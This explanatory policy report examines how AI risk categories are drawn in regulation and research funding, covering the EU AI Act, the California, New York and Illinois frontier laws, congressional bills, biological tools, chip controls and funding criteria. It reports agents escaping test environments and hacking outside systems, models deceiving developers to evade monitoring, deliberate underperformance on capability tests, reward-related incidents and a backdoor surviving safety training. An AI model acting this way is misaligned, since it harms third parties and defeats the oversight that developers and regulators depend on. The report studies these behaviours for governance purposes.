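|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Mowshowitz found that the loss of OpenAI's models also barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, when the models learned to reason at length.

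Loss is also easy to game. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example from the AI Futures Project. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, which makes both the loss (−ln 0) and the perplexity infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but a company might have honest reasons to change how it divides text into tokens or what it trains a model to predict, and it could be hard to say whether that counted as cheating.

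Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to slow AI down could therefore make the models it allows less safe.

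Larsen and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still support the proposal. They think existing pre-trained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, so a lasting slowdown would need other limits too. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. Someone could steal the unused methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. A delay still gives society time, and strengthening a weak shared standard could be easier than creating one from scratch.

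That seems right as long as the limit is only one of several. Pachocki also proposed "other measurements," which partly answers Kaplan's first and third objections if those measurements cover the finished model. Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and would have outside auditors work inside the companies. Auditors would be necessary whichever measure the companies chose, because a developer could also lower a capability score by training a model to do badly on the tests.

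### When general ability predicts dangerous ability

General measures are most informative when a dangerous task uses the same skills as ordinary work. Hacking, for example, requires programming, planning and persistence, and AISI regards progress in it as increasingly a by-product of general improvement. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* found a similar pattern in biology. Across 11 language models, scores on biology with possible harmful uses correlated with general reasoning ability. The study is old (the best performers were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus), but the result is unsurprising, because these models learn everything from the same text.

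A correlation across very different models can be much weaker among similar ones. If a group includes GPT-2 and GPT-4, GPT-4 will score higher on almost any test. But a regulator usually has to compare the current leading models, whose general scores may differ by only a few points. When scores are that close, one company's extra training in programming can affect hacking ability more than the difference in general scores does.

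Dangerous ability can also jump while general ability rises smoothly, because a small gain in reliability at each step can make a long attack far more likely to succeed. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's hardest network, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run.

General measures don't work at all for biological tools, which may be able to predict how a virus could evade immunity even if they can't answer a simple question in English. The Global Risk Index therefore had to assess these tools by their specific abilities. Special training can also make a model's general ability a poor guide to a specific one, as it did in the persuasion study published in *Science*.

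A general score is therefore useful for deciding when to run dangerous-capability tests. A large rise on the Epoch index is a good reason to repeat the hacking and biology tests immediately. Evaluators can skip these tests for a general language model that scores far below those already tested, unless someone has given it special training or connected it to a dangerous tool.

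## Risk categories in law and policy

A legislator who wants extra safeguards for dangerous AI systems has to write a test that companies can apply to themselves, preferably before training. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, which makes it a practical test, but it has become a poor guide to a model's abilities. A revenue threshold exempts small companies, though they can also build dangerous systems. A capability test measures danger more directly, but nobody knows the result until the model exists. Rules can also depend on use, so that a program is regulated more strictly in a power station than in a game.

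Most of the new laws use compute, often combined with revenue, to determine what they cover, and they apply only to general models. They therefore cover many general agents but almost no narrow systems. Separate export rules cover chips.

### The European Union's systemic-risk models

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that a model can also qualify on other criteria, including its abilities and number of users.

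The developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights, which can exempt developers of ordinary models from some documentation requirements.

Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that they always have to assess under the code:

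- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation

These companies also have to look for other risks and repeat the process until every risk is acceptable. The amount of compute therefore determines which companies have to investigate, and the safeguards a model needs depend on its capabilities. The risks in the code include manipulation, which OpenAI no longer tracks in its own safety framework.

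A company would find it hard to avoid these rules by relabelling a general model as a narrow one, because the Commission's guidelines classify models by what they can do. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes their example of a model that passes the 10²³ threshold and generates text but isn't general-purpose, since it can only transcribe speech competently. The model behind a chatbot sold as a transcription service would still be general-purpose, because the Act regulates the model separately from the product around it.

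Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) lists weather models as another likely exemption and says the Commission expects its criteria to change with the technology. The criteria had already changed from an earlier draft, which set a lower compute threshold. Exempting weather and transcription models adds little risk, but the same reasoning also exempts a narrow model that designs viruses.

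The Act covers some narrow systems through a list of high-risk uses, such as helping to run water or electricity supplies. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The list does not include protein design, and the Act exempts purely military systems.

### Escaped agents and the research exemption

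Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents left their test environments and hacked other systems. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

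Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Their basis is that the Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. On the lawyers' reading, an agent could break into a hospital's network during a test without its developer breaching the Act, though laws against hacking would still apply.

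The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but that exception is meant for deliberate trials, and nobody intended these agents to reach real systems as they did. A better argument against the lawyers is that developers have to notify the Commission while they are still developing a systemic-risk model. That duty would make little sense if the Act applied only once a model was on sale.

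Whoever is right about the law, the exemption for unreleased systems is badly suited to agents. An unreleased agent can already act on the outside world, whereas an unreleased chatbot can do little to outsiders. A developer's newest and least understood agents are usually unreleased, so a duty that begins when the product goes on sale may come too late to prevent loss of control.

### Three state laws with one template

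California's SB 53 focuses more on what happens inside companies. *California SB 53* (2025), the text in AGORA's public database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer with such a model and annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased weights and manages the risk from its own internal use of the model. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of that internal risk, normally every three months.

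The New York and Illinois laws use the same two triggers and impose nearly the same duties. The main differences appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Starts | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
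| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Yearly review of the definitions |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Registration with a state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly independent audit |

In all three states, the deadline is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for breaking its own framework. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, 500 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a unit in November to enforce New York's law.

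Illinois has gone furthest on outside checks. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or being paid according to what they find. But the auditors check whether the company has done what the law requires, which includes following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could follow it fully and still pass.

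The states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. An event that killed five million people would be 100,000 times as deadly as this threshold, but a low threshold is reasonable in law because regulators want to learn from smaller disasters before a larger one happens. The harm must also come from a single incident involving weapons assistance, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. This definition would not easily cover a gradual transfer of power to AI, or a war that started because two governments feared each other's AI programmes.

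The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a general model. This is a rough test of counterfactual effect, since a model adds little by repeating a textbook. But it could miss real uplift if a model found scattered facts and turned them into instructions that a beginner could follow. A court would have to decide whether the scattered facts were similar enough to the instructions.

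The rules for reporting incidents are narrower still. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt. If an agent hacked an outside company during a test but hurt nobody, did limited damage and did not deceive its developer, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

The compute threshold may be the most urgent weakness. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models fall below it, so some of the world's most capable models may not count as frontier models under any of the three laws. Leading companies often publish safety assessments anyway, but the laws were meant to require them.

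California's legislators expected their categories to become outdated. They required the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and wrote in the law that models from smaller companies may later pose significant catastrophic risk. An annual review is a good idea, but the legislature would still have to pass any changes the department recommends.

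### Three proposals before Congress

No federal law yet sets safety standards for frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

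| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside companies | Binding standards, liability and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

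The proposals rely less on compute than the state laws do, because officials could act on what evaluators found. An official could stop a dangerous model that cost little to train if the law covered its developer, but deciding which developers to cover is still difficult. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which set duties by the size of the developer. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the previous draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, so a non-profit with a powerful model could have been exempt.

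That early draft did improve on the state laws in other ways. It did not require that a catastrophe come from a single incident, or that a reportable incident cause actual harm. But it left out models that deceive their developers. A better definition would cover both deception and near misses, the incidents most likely to give a warning in time.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the risks from agents. It would have evaluators test models before a company used them internally, which avoids the European dispute over unreleased models. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, such as hacking an uninvolved company. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

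The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive before then. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but would have to use them before the regular evaluations existed.

Congress has moved towards stricter rules over the year. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. In September, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged senators to let states go further. It also asked for binding government standards, arguing that transparency alone would not be enough.

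The companies have their own proposals, including a draft bill that Anthropic circulated. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. The Next Web reports that, under the draft, the government would have had to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That would be hard to show for a biological capability, whose danger might not be apparent until somebody used it. Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

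### The gap for biological tools

The three state laws apply only to models designed for general output, so none covers a narrow biological tool, however dangerous. Even a broad biological model would probably fall below their compute threshold. Training the largest version of Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of the states' threshold of 10²⁶ and a fifth of the EU's 10²⁵. The Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model also requires that it generate language, images or video, and Evo 2 generates DNA sequences.

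Universities and non-profits build many of these tools, so revenue is also a poor trigger for regulation. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. The exemption protects ordinary science from rules meant for large companies, but an open tool from a university is as easy to download as one from a company.

A US rule briefly addressed this problem. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about 20. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the state laws kept only the 10²⁶ threshold.

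Restoring the threshold would help regulators find large biological models, but it would also catch harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. A better trigger would be a short list of abilities, such as predicting which mutations help a pandemic virus evade immunity. Developers would check each new tool against the list before release, and only tools with a listed ability would need outside review. The list would need frequent updates.

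Another approach is to control the data, as RAND has proposed. Some biosecurity researchers want security levels for data, like those for laboratories. Most data would stay open, but only approved researchers could use the small part most useful for making a pathogen more dangerous. This would work best for new measurements, because old data are already on many people's computers. Lukosiute, working with Evo 2 over a weekend, showed how easily someone can add public data back to an open model.

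Screening DNA orders is useful because it doesn't depend on which AI system produced the design. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise the screening rules for federally funded research. A Senate bill that Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would go further by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. This requirement is probably the most valuable rule against biological misuse, because without it an attacker can choose a seller that doesn't screen.

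### What the chip rule targets

Rules on infrastructure mostly depend on who uses it. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Earlier controls covered exports of the chips themselves, so Chinese developers could rent the same chips in other countries.

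The rule could delay new models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

US export controls on AI chips most directly target the risk that China will gain a military or economic advantage from AI. They do little to stop a small group from misusing a model, because such a group needs few chips. They also don't prevent an American company from training a system that nobody can control. A rule aimed at loss of control would apply based on what a data centre was running, regardless of who owned it.

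Chip export controls may affect catastrophic risk indirectly. The best open models are Chinese, so slower Chinese development could give defenders more time before a model with the next dangerous ability is free to download. But if China's leaders concluded that the United States was trying to secure a decisive lead, they might put more money into domestic chips and less effort into safety. The controls could then make conflict more likely. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

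In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The controls would therefore not withdraw any model that attackers can already download.

### Aguirre's liability rules and compute caps

Aguirre proposes rules based on the kind of AI rather than the company's nationality or revenue. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning a victim would not have to prove the developer had been careless. Systems without this combination could qualify for a safe harbour that protects their developers from strict liability. This would give companies a financial reason to build controllable tools, even if no regulator had studied their product.

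Liability gives companies a good incentive to prevent harms of ordinary size. A company that expected to pay for every network its agents hacked would spend more on containing those agents. Liability works less well for catastrophes. Five million deaths at $10 million each would come to $50 trillion, far more than any company could pay, and there might be no functioning court to hear the case. Liability therefore needs support from rules that apply before the harm occurs.

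Under Aguirre's proposal, the most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed them, while weaker or more specialised systems would face lighter oversight. Governments would also cap the computation used both to train AI systems and to run them. They could enforce the caps partly through security features in the chips.

The categories would be hardest to apply to borderline cases. Suppose a company trains a general model to wait for approval after every step, and claims the safe harbour because the model lacks autonomy. A customer could write agent software that approves every step automatically. The safe harbour should therefore depend on how easily users can add the missing property. A company that keeps its model's weights private and blocks such software would have a much better claim than one that publishes the weights.

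People can also combine narrow tools into a general system. A planning program, a hacking program and a persuasion program might each qualify for a safe harbour, even though a system that links them has all three dangerous properties. The law could hold whoever links them liable, which would be a fair rule for a large company but would hardly deter a criminal. Regulators could also withdraw a tool's safe harbour if it proved dangerous in combination with others.

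A cap on compute avoids these arguments, because renaming a product doesn't change how many operations it uses. Capping the computation used to run systems would also cover something the state laws miss. They count only the computation used in training, so they ignore what a rich user could achieve by paying for more computation on each task. But a fixed cap becomes less effective as methods improve, and it would not stop a small biological tool. Caps are therefore most useful against large-scale loss of control, which is also Aguirre's main concern.

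### Would it be better to slow everything?

If risk categories are hard to draw, developers could slow all frontier work instead. Anthropic took a step in this direction in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

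In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project gave a median forecast that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or less than half a day for each week of delay. The effect would be small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, its existing models can improve through reinforcement learning, and its rivals have not stopped. Three extra days would barely help a power company that needs two years to replace its equipment.

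The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix security flaws or train a safer model. It could also make a joint slowdown easier to negotiate by showing that a leading company will accept some disadvantage. Neither benefit would appear in a forecast of when dangerous capabilities arrive.

A slowdown by every leading developer could achieve much more. If a dangerous ability would arrive in three years and defenders need four years to prepare, slowing progress by a quarter would give them just enough time. Officials would not have to predict which advance would be dangerous, and no company could avoid the limit by relabelling its model. But a slowdown would also delay useful work, including work on vaccines and on finding software flaws, so defenders who depended on better AI might need longer than four years.

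The SAFE AI Act's proposed limits fall between the two approaches, because a regulator could restrict the growth of frontier capabilities without restricting a weather model or a Go program. Frontier capabilities are a better target than all of AI, since automated research could make every other danger arrive sooner. The limits would still need to be accompanied by rules for biological tools and DNA orders, because an attacker could keep using models and tools that are already public, no matter how slowly frontier capabilities grew.

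## Risk categories in research funding

A research funder can act earlier than a regulator because it chooses between projects before anyone builds them. It has less power to stop a project, since a company or another country may pay for one that it turns down. But a refusal can delay the work, and a funder can also influence which technologies arrive first.

### Protective technologies first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, but that people could still slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying the development and spread of biological weapons.

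Even when an attack and the defence against it will both arrive whatever a funder does, funding can change the risk by changing the time between them. Suppose a new kind of attack will become possible in five years and the defence will be ready in seven. If the attack brings a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe until the defence exists, the two-year gap adds about 2 percentage points of risk. A grant that brings the defence forward by six months cuts this to about 1.5 points, and one that brings the attack forward by six months raises it to about 2.5.

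*Differential technology development* (2022), a working paper by Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues, turns the idea into a principle for funders and regulators, recommending that they advance three kinds of technology ahead of risky ones. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people from a harm. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous. Substitutes, such as low-emission energy in place of fossil fuels, do the same job with less risk. The principle works only if somebody can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the principle, which is still meant for government and philanthropic research funders, among others.

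Foreseeing the effects is often harder. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute points out that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield stops missiles, but it could also tempt its owner to strike first by weakening the enemy's ability to retaliate. Bostrom's 2002 paper itself recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would now call that protective.

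Nielsen worries that funders increasingly base decisions on the risk category assigned to research. It is usually clear whether an existing product reduces risk, as flame-retardant building materials do, but much less clear for research whose effects may take decades to appear. Nielsen recommends that several independent groups regularly assess each line of work.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

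Research on AI safety can also bring dangerous abilities closer. AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside call this side effect a capabilities externality. Reinforcement learning from human preferences is a plausible example because it was meant to help people convey their goals to AI systems, and developers now use it to train chatbots.

Hendrycks and Woodside suggest dividing broad safety goals into parts. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (expressing the right amount of confidence) and honesty (reporting what one believes). They count accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety goals, because a model that knows more will make fewer false statements but may still lie.

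They also want researchers to measure a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety. Image classifiers that are better at recognising ordinary pictures tend to be better at noticing unusual ones too. So a project that improves both by the usual amount has mostly made the classifier more capable, while one that improves the detection of unusual pictures at the same level of accuracy has helped safety in particular.

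*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of test to whole benchmarks. It gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean more capable models tended to be less safe.

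| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
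| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined largely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and report its higher score on one of these benchmarks as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They name grant applications as one cause, because researchers have a reason to describe ordinary capability work as safety work when a funder wants to fund safety.

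The study is better evidence about which problems will shrink on their own than about which projects would also advance capabilities. A high correlation shows that more capable models do better on the benchmark, but not that work to improve the benchmark score would make models more capable. A funder can reasonably give truthfulness research lower priority because later models will probably become more truthful without it, but should not assume that such research is dangerous.

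The models in that study are now old, and newer results are less clear-cut. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for agents. One benchmark asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. A model's general knowledge correlated strongly with its overall accuracy on this benchmark (0.71) but hardly at all with how well it recognised harmless records (0.16). The second correlation had been 0.85 when only nine models had been tested, so correlations from small samples can mislead. A model could also inflate its headline score by always answering "unsafe", which would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

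*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites a finding that honesty doesn't correlate with general capability, which supports treating honesty and accuracy as separate categories. *aiXamine* (2026) found that safety scores within several model families rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters, but much less beyond that. Differences in training mattered more than size alone, so funders can't rely on scale alone to make models safe.

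Funders may find it most useful to measure how the work of making a model safe grows with the model's size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) represents this work as B = aN^α, where N is the model's size and an α below 1 means the work grows more slowly than the model. For small text classifiers, the computation needed to resist attacks grew with an α of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much.

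In a pilot study of Qwen2.5 models, the exponent α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting stated risky preferences. For sycophancy it was about 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell whether the true value is above or below 1. A planted backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) survived safety training at four of five model sizes when the training did not target the trigger. Canale draws no conclusion about the leading models, and the exponents for false answers and risky preferences rose towards 1 among the larger models tested. Still, the results agree with the older study that false answers get easier to correct as models grow and that sycophancy is more persistent. On this evidence, a funder should prefer work on sycophancy or backdoors to work on factual accuracy.

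### Three grant applications

Suppose a funder can support one of three projects: a better game-playing program, a biological design tool that anyone could download, or improved agent software. The funder estimates how much each advance would change the yearly chance of a catastrophe, in chances per million. It also estimates how many years the grant would bring the advance forward (the counterfactual effect). The added risk is (direct harm + spillover − defensive benefit) × years brought forward. The numbers in this example are invented.

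| Project | Direct harm | Spillover | Defensive benefit | Years brought forward | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing program | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Open biological tool | 40 | 10 | 30 | 2 | 40 |
| Agent software | 60 | 90 | 50 | 0.1 | 10 |

The game project has a little spillover because some techniques developed for games have been used in general models. The agent software has a lot because it would make many other systems more capable. But large companies are already working on agent software, so the grant brings it forward by only about five weeks. Few companies have a reason to build this biological tool, so without the grant it would arrive two years later.

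The ranking of the two projects depends on the counterfactual estimate of how much sooner each would arrive with the grant. The agent software would add 100 in a million to the risk of catastrophe each year, compared with 20 in a million for the biological tool. The tool still ranks higher because the grant would bring it forward by much more. If the grant brought the agent software forward by more than about five months, the software would rank higher.

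The biological tool adds to total risk only if its expected harm exceeds its defensive benefit. If the benefit were 60 instead of 30, perhaps because the tool helps scientists design vaccines, it would reduce total risk by 20. The funder should therefore spend its review time on those two estimates. The game project's spillover matters much less, since it would have to be 40 times as large to match the biological tool.

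### Would a refusal make a difference?

In the table, refusing to fund the agent software counts as only a five-week delay, because somebody else is expected to pay for it. But if ten funders each expect one of the others to say yes, all ten may decide that refusing is pointless, even though a joint refusal could delay the work for much longer. Funders could avoid this by agreeing on a short list of projects that none of them will support without safeguards.

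The risk also depends on the size of the grant. Anthropic's commitment of up to $100 million in free model use for finding software flaws is far larger than most public grants for AI research. A small grant will rarely change the pace of a field where companies spend so much, but it can matter more for biological tools, which can be cheap to modify, as Lukosiute's retraining of Evo 2 showed. Funding protective research through small grants also assumes that they can make a difference.

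A stronger objection is that nobody can foresee most spillover. A reviewer of the early work on policy-gradient methods, for example, could hardly have predicted their use in language models. This is a good reason not to refuse a project over a vague chain of possibilities, but a weaker reason to ignore a direct path to spillover, such as agent software that other developers can connect to their models on the day of its release. Funders can pay in stages and reconsider when new evidence appears, though stopping payments can't withdraw software that is already public.

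Refusing a grant can also lead to deaths, so a funder that counts only the risks will turn down some projects it should support. In the example, the biological tool adds 40 chances in a million of a catastrophe. If that catastrophe would kill five million people, the expected loss is 200 lives. If the tool also made a treatment that saves 150 people a year available two years sooner, it would save 300 lives. On those numbers, refusing the grant would do more harm than good, unless the catastrophe could also do lasting damage to humanity's future.

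### What funders ask for now

AISI's main research fund, the Alignment Project, concentrates on protective work, funding research on how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Its partners include UK Research and Innovation (Britain's main public research funder), the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and Anthropic. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to UK AISI, or roughly £450,000 each on average.

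UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for first-stage proposals: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team can deliver. None covers whether the work would also make AI systems more capable. Each partner may apply its own criteria to full applications, so some could still consider this. Adding this criterion to the common list would take little effort, and applicants could address it by reporting their method's effect on general ability.

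UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund* sought research that would not happen without its grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The same test would be useful for harms, because a project that nobody else would fund can also create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, has changed its plans because AI advanced so quickly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now supports open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents produce software with mathematical proofs that it behaves as intended. ARIA also offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds a cybersecurity product, which AI tools will verify and attack.

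This is close to what Bostrom recommended, since verified software would make hacking harder. But better proof tools could also advance AI capabilities by providing more automatic checks for reinforcement learning. That risk may be acceptable, because companies are already building similar tools and many organisations need more secure software. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) raises the same issue more directly. It offers £100,000 to £3 million for projects that include open-source agents and components for secure negotiation between agents. A funder could ask such teams to release the security components first and to test how much the complete agent adds to hacking ability before publishing it.

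### Conditions on release

A funder can also restrict access to a tool it pays for. It could require the developers of the biological tool to keep the weights private and let approved researchers use the tool through an online service. In the example, this might cut direct harm from 40 to 5 and spillover from 10 to 5. Most vaccine researchers would still have access, so the defensive benefit might fall only from 30 to 25. Over two years, the project would then reduce risk by 30 instead of adding 40, while keeping most of its medical value.

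The condition has to last, because if somebody stole the weights after one year, the first year's reduction of 15 would be followed by an increase of 20 in the second, and the project would add risk overall. A grant for a dangerous tool should therefore include money for security. ARIA planned something similar for AI research before it changed course. Its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered a single £18 million grant to a non-profit that would also work on improving governance and security standards.

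Funders can also restrict access to results. Publishing the general finding but sharing the sensitive data only with approved researchers lets other scientists check the work without making a usable tool public. AISI is stricter with its own work and leaves the details of its dual-use science research (science with both helpful and harmful uses) out of its published agenda.

Applicants may not be the best judges of their own projects' dangers, since disclosing a danger could lose them the grant. *Do not only apply precaution afterwards*, from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch organisation that studies technology and society, says that funders can require a programme to organise critical counter-research, as the Dutch nanotechnology programme NanoNext did. For the biological tool, the funder could set aside £50,000 of a £1 million grant for independent testers to check the estimates of direct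 harm and defensive benefit before the developers decide how to release the tool.
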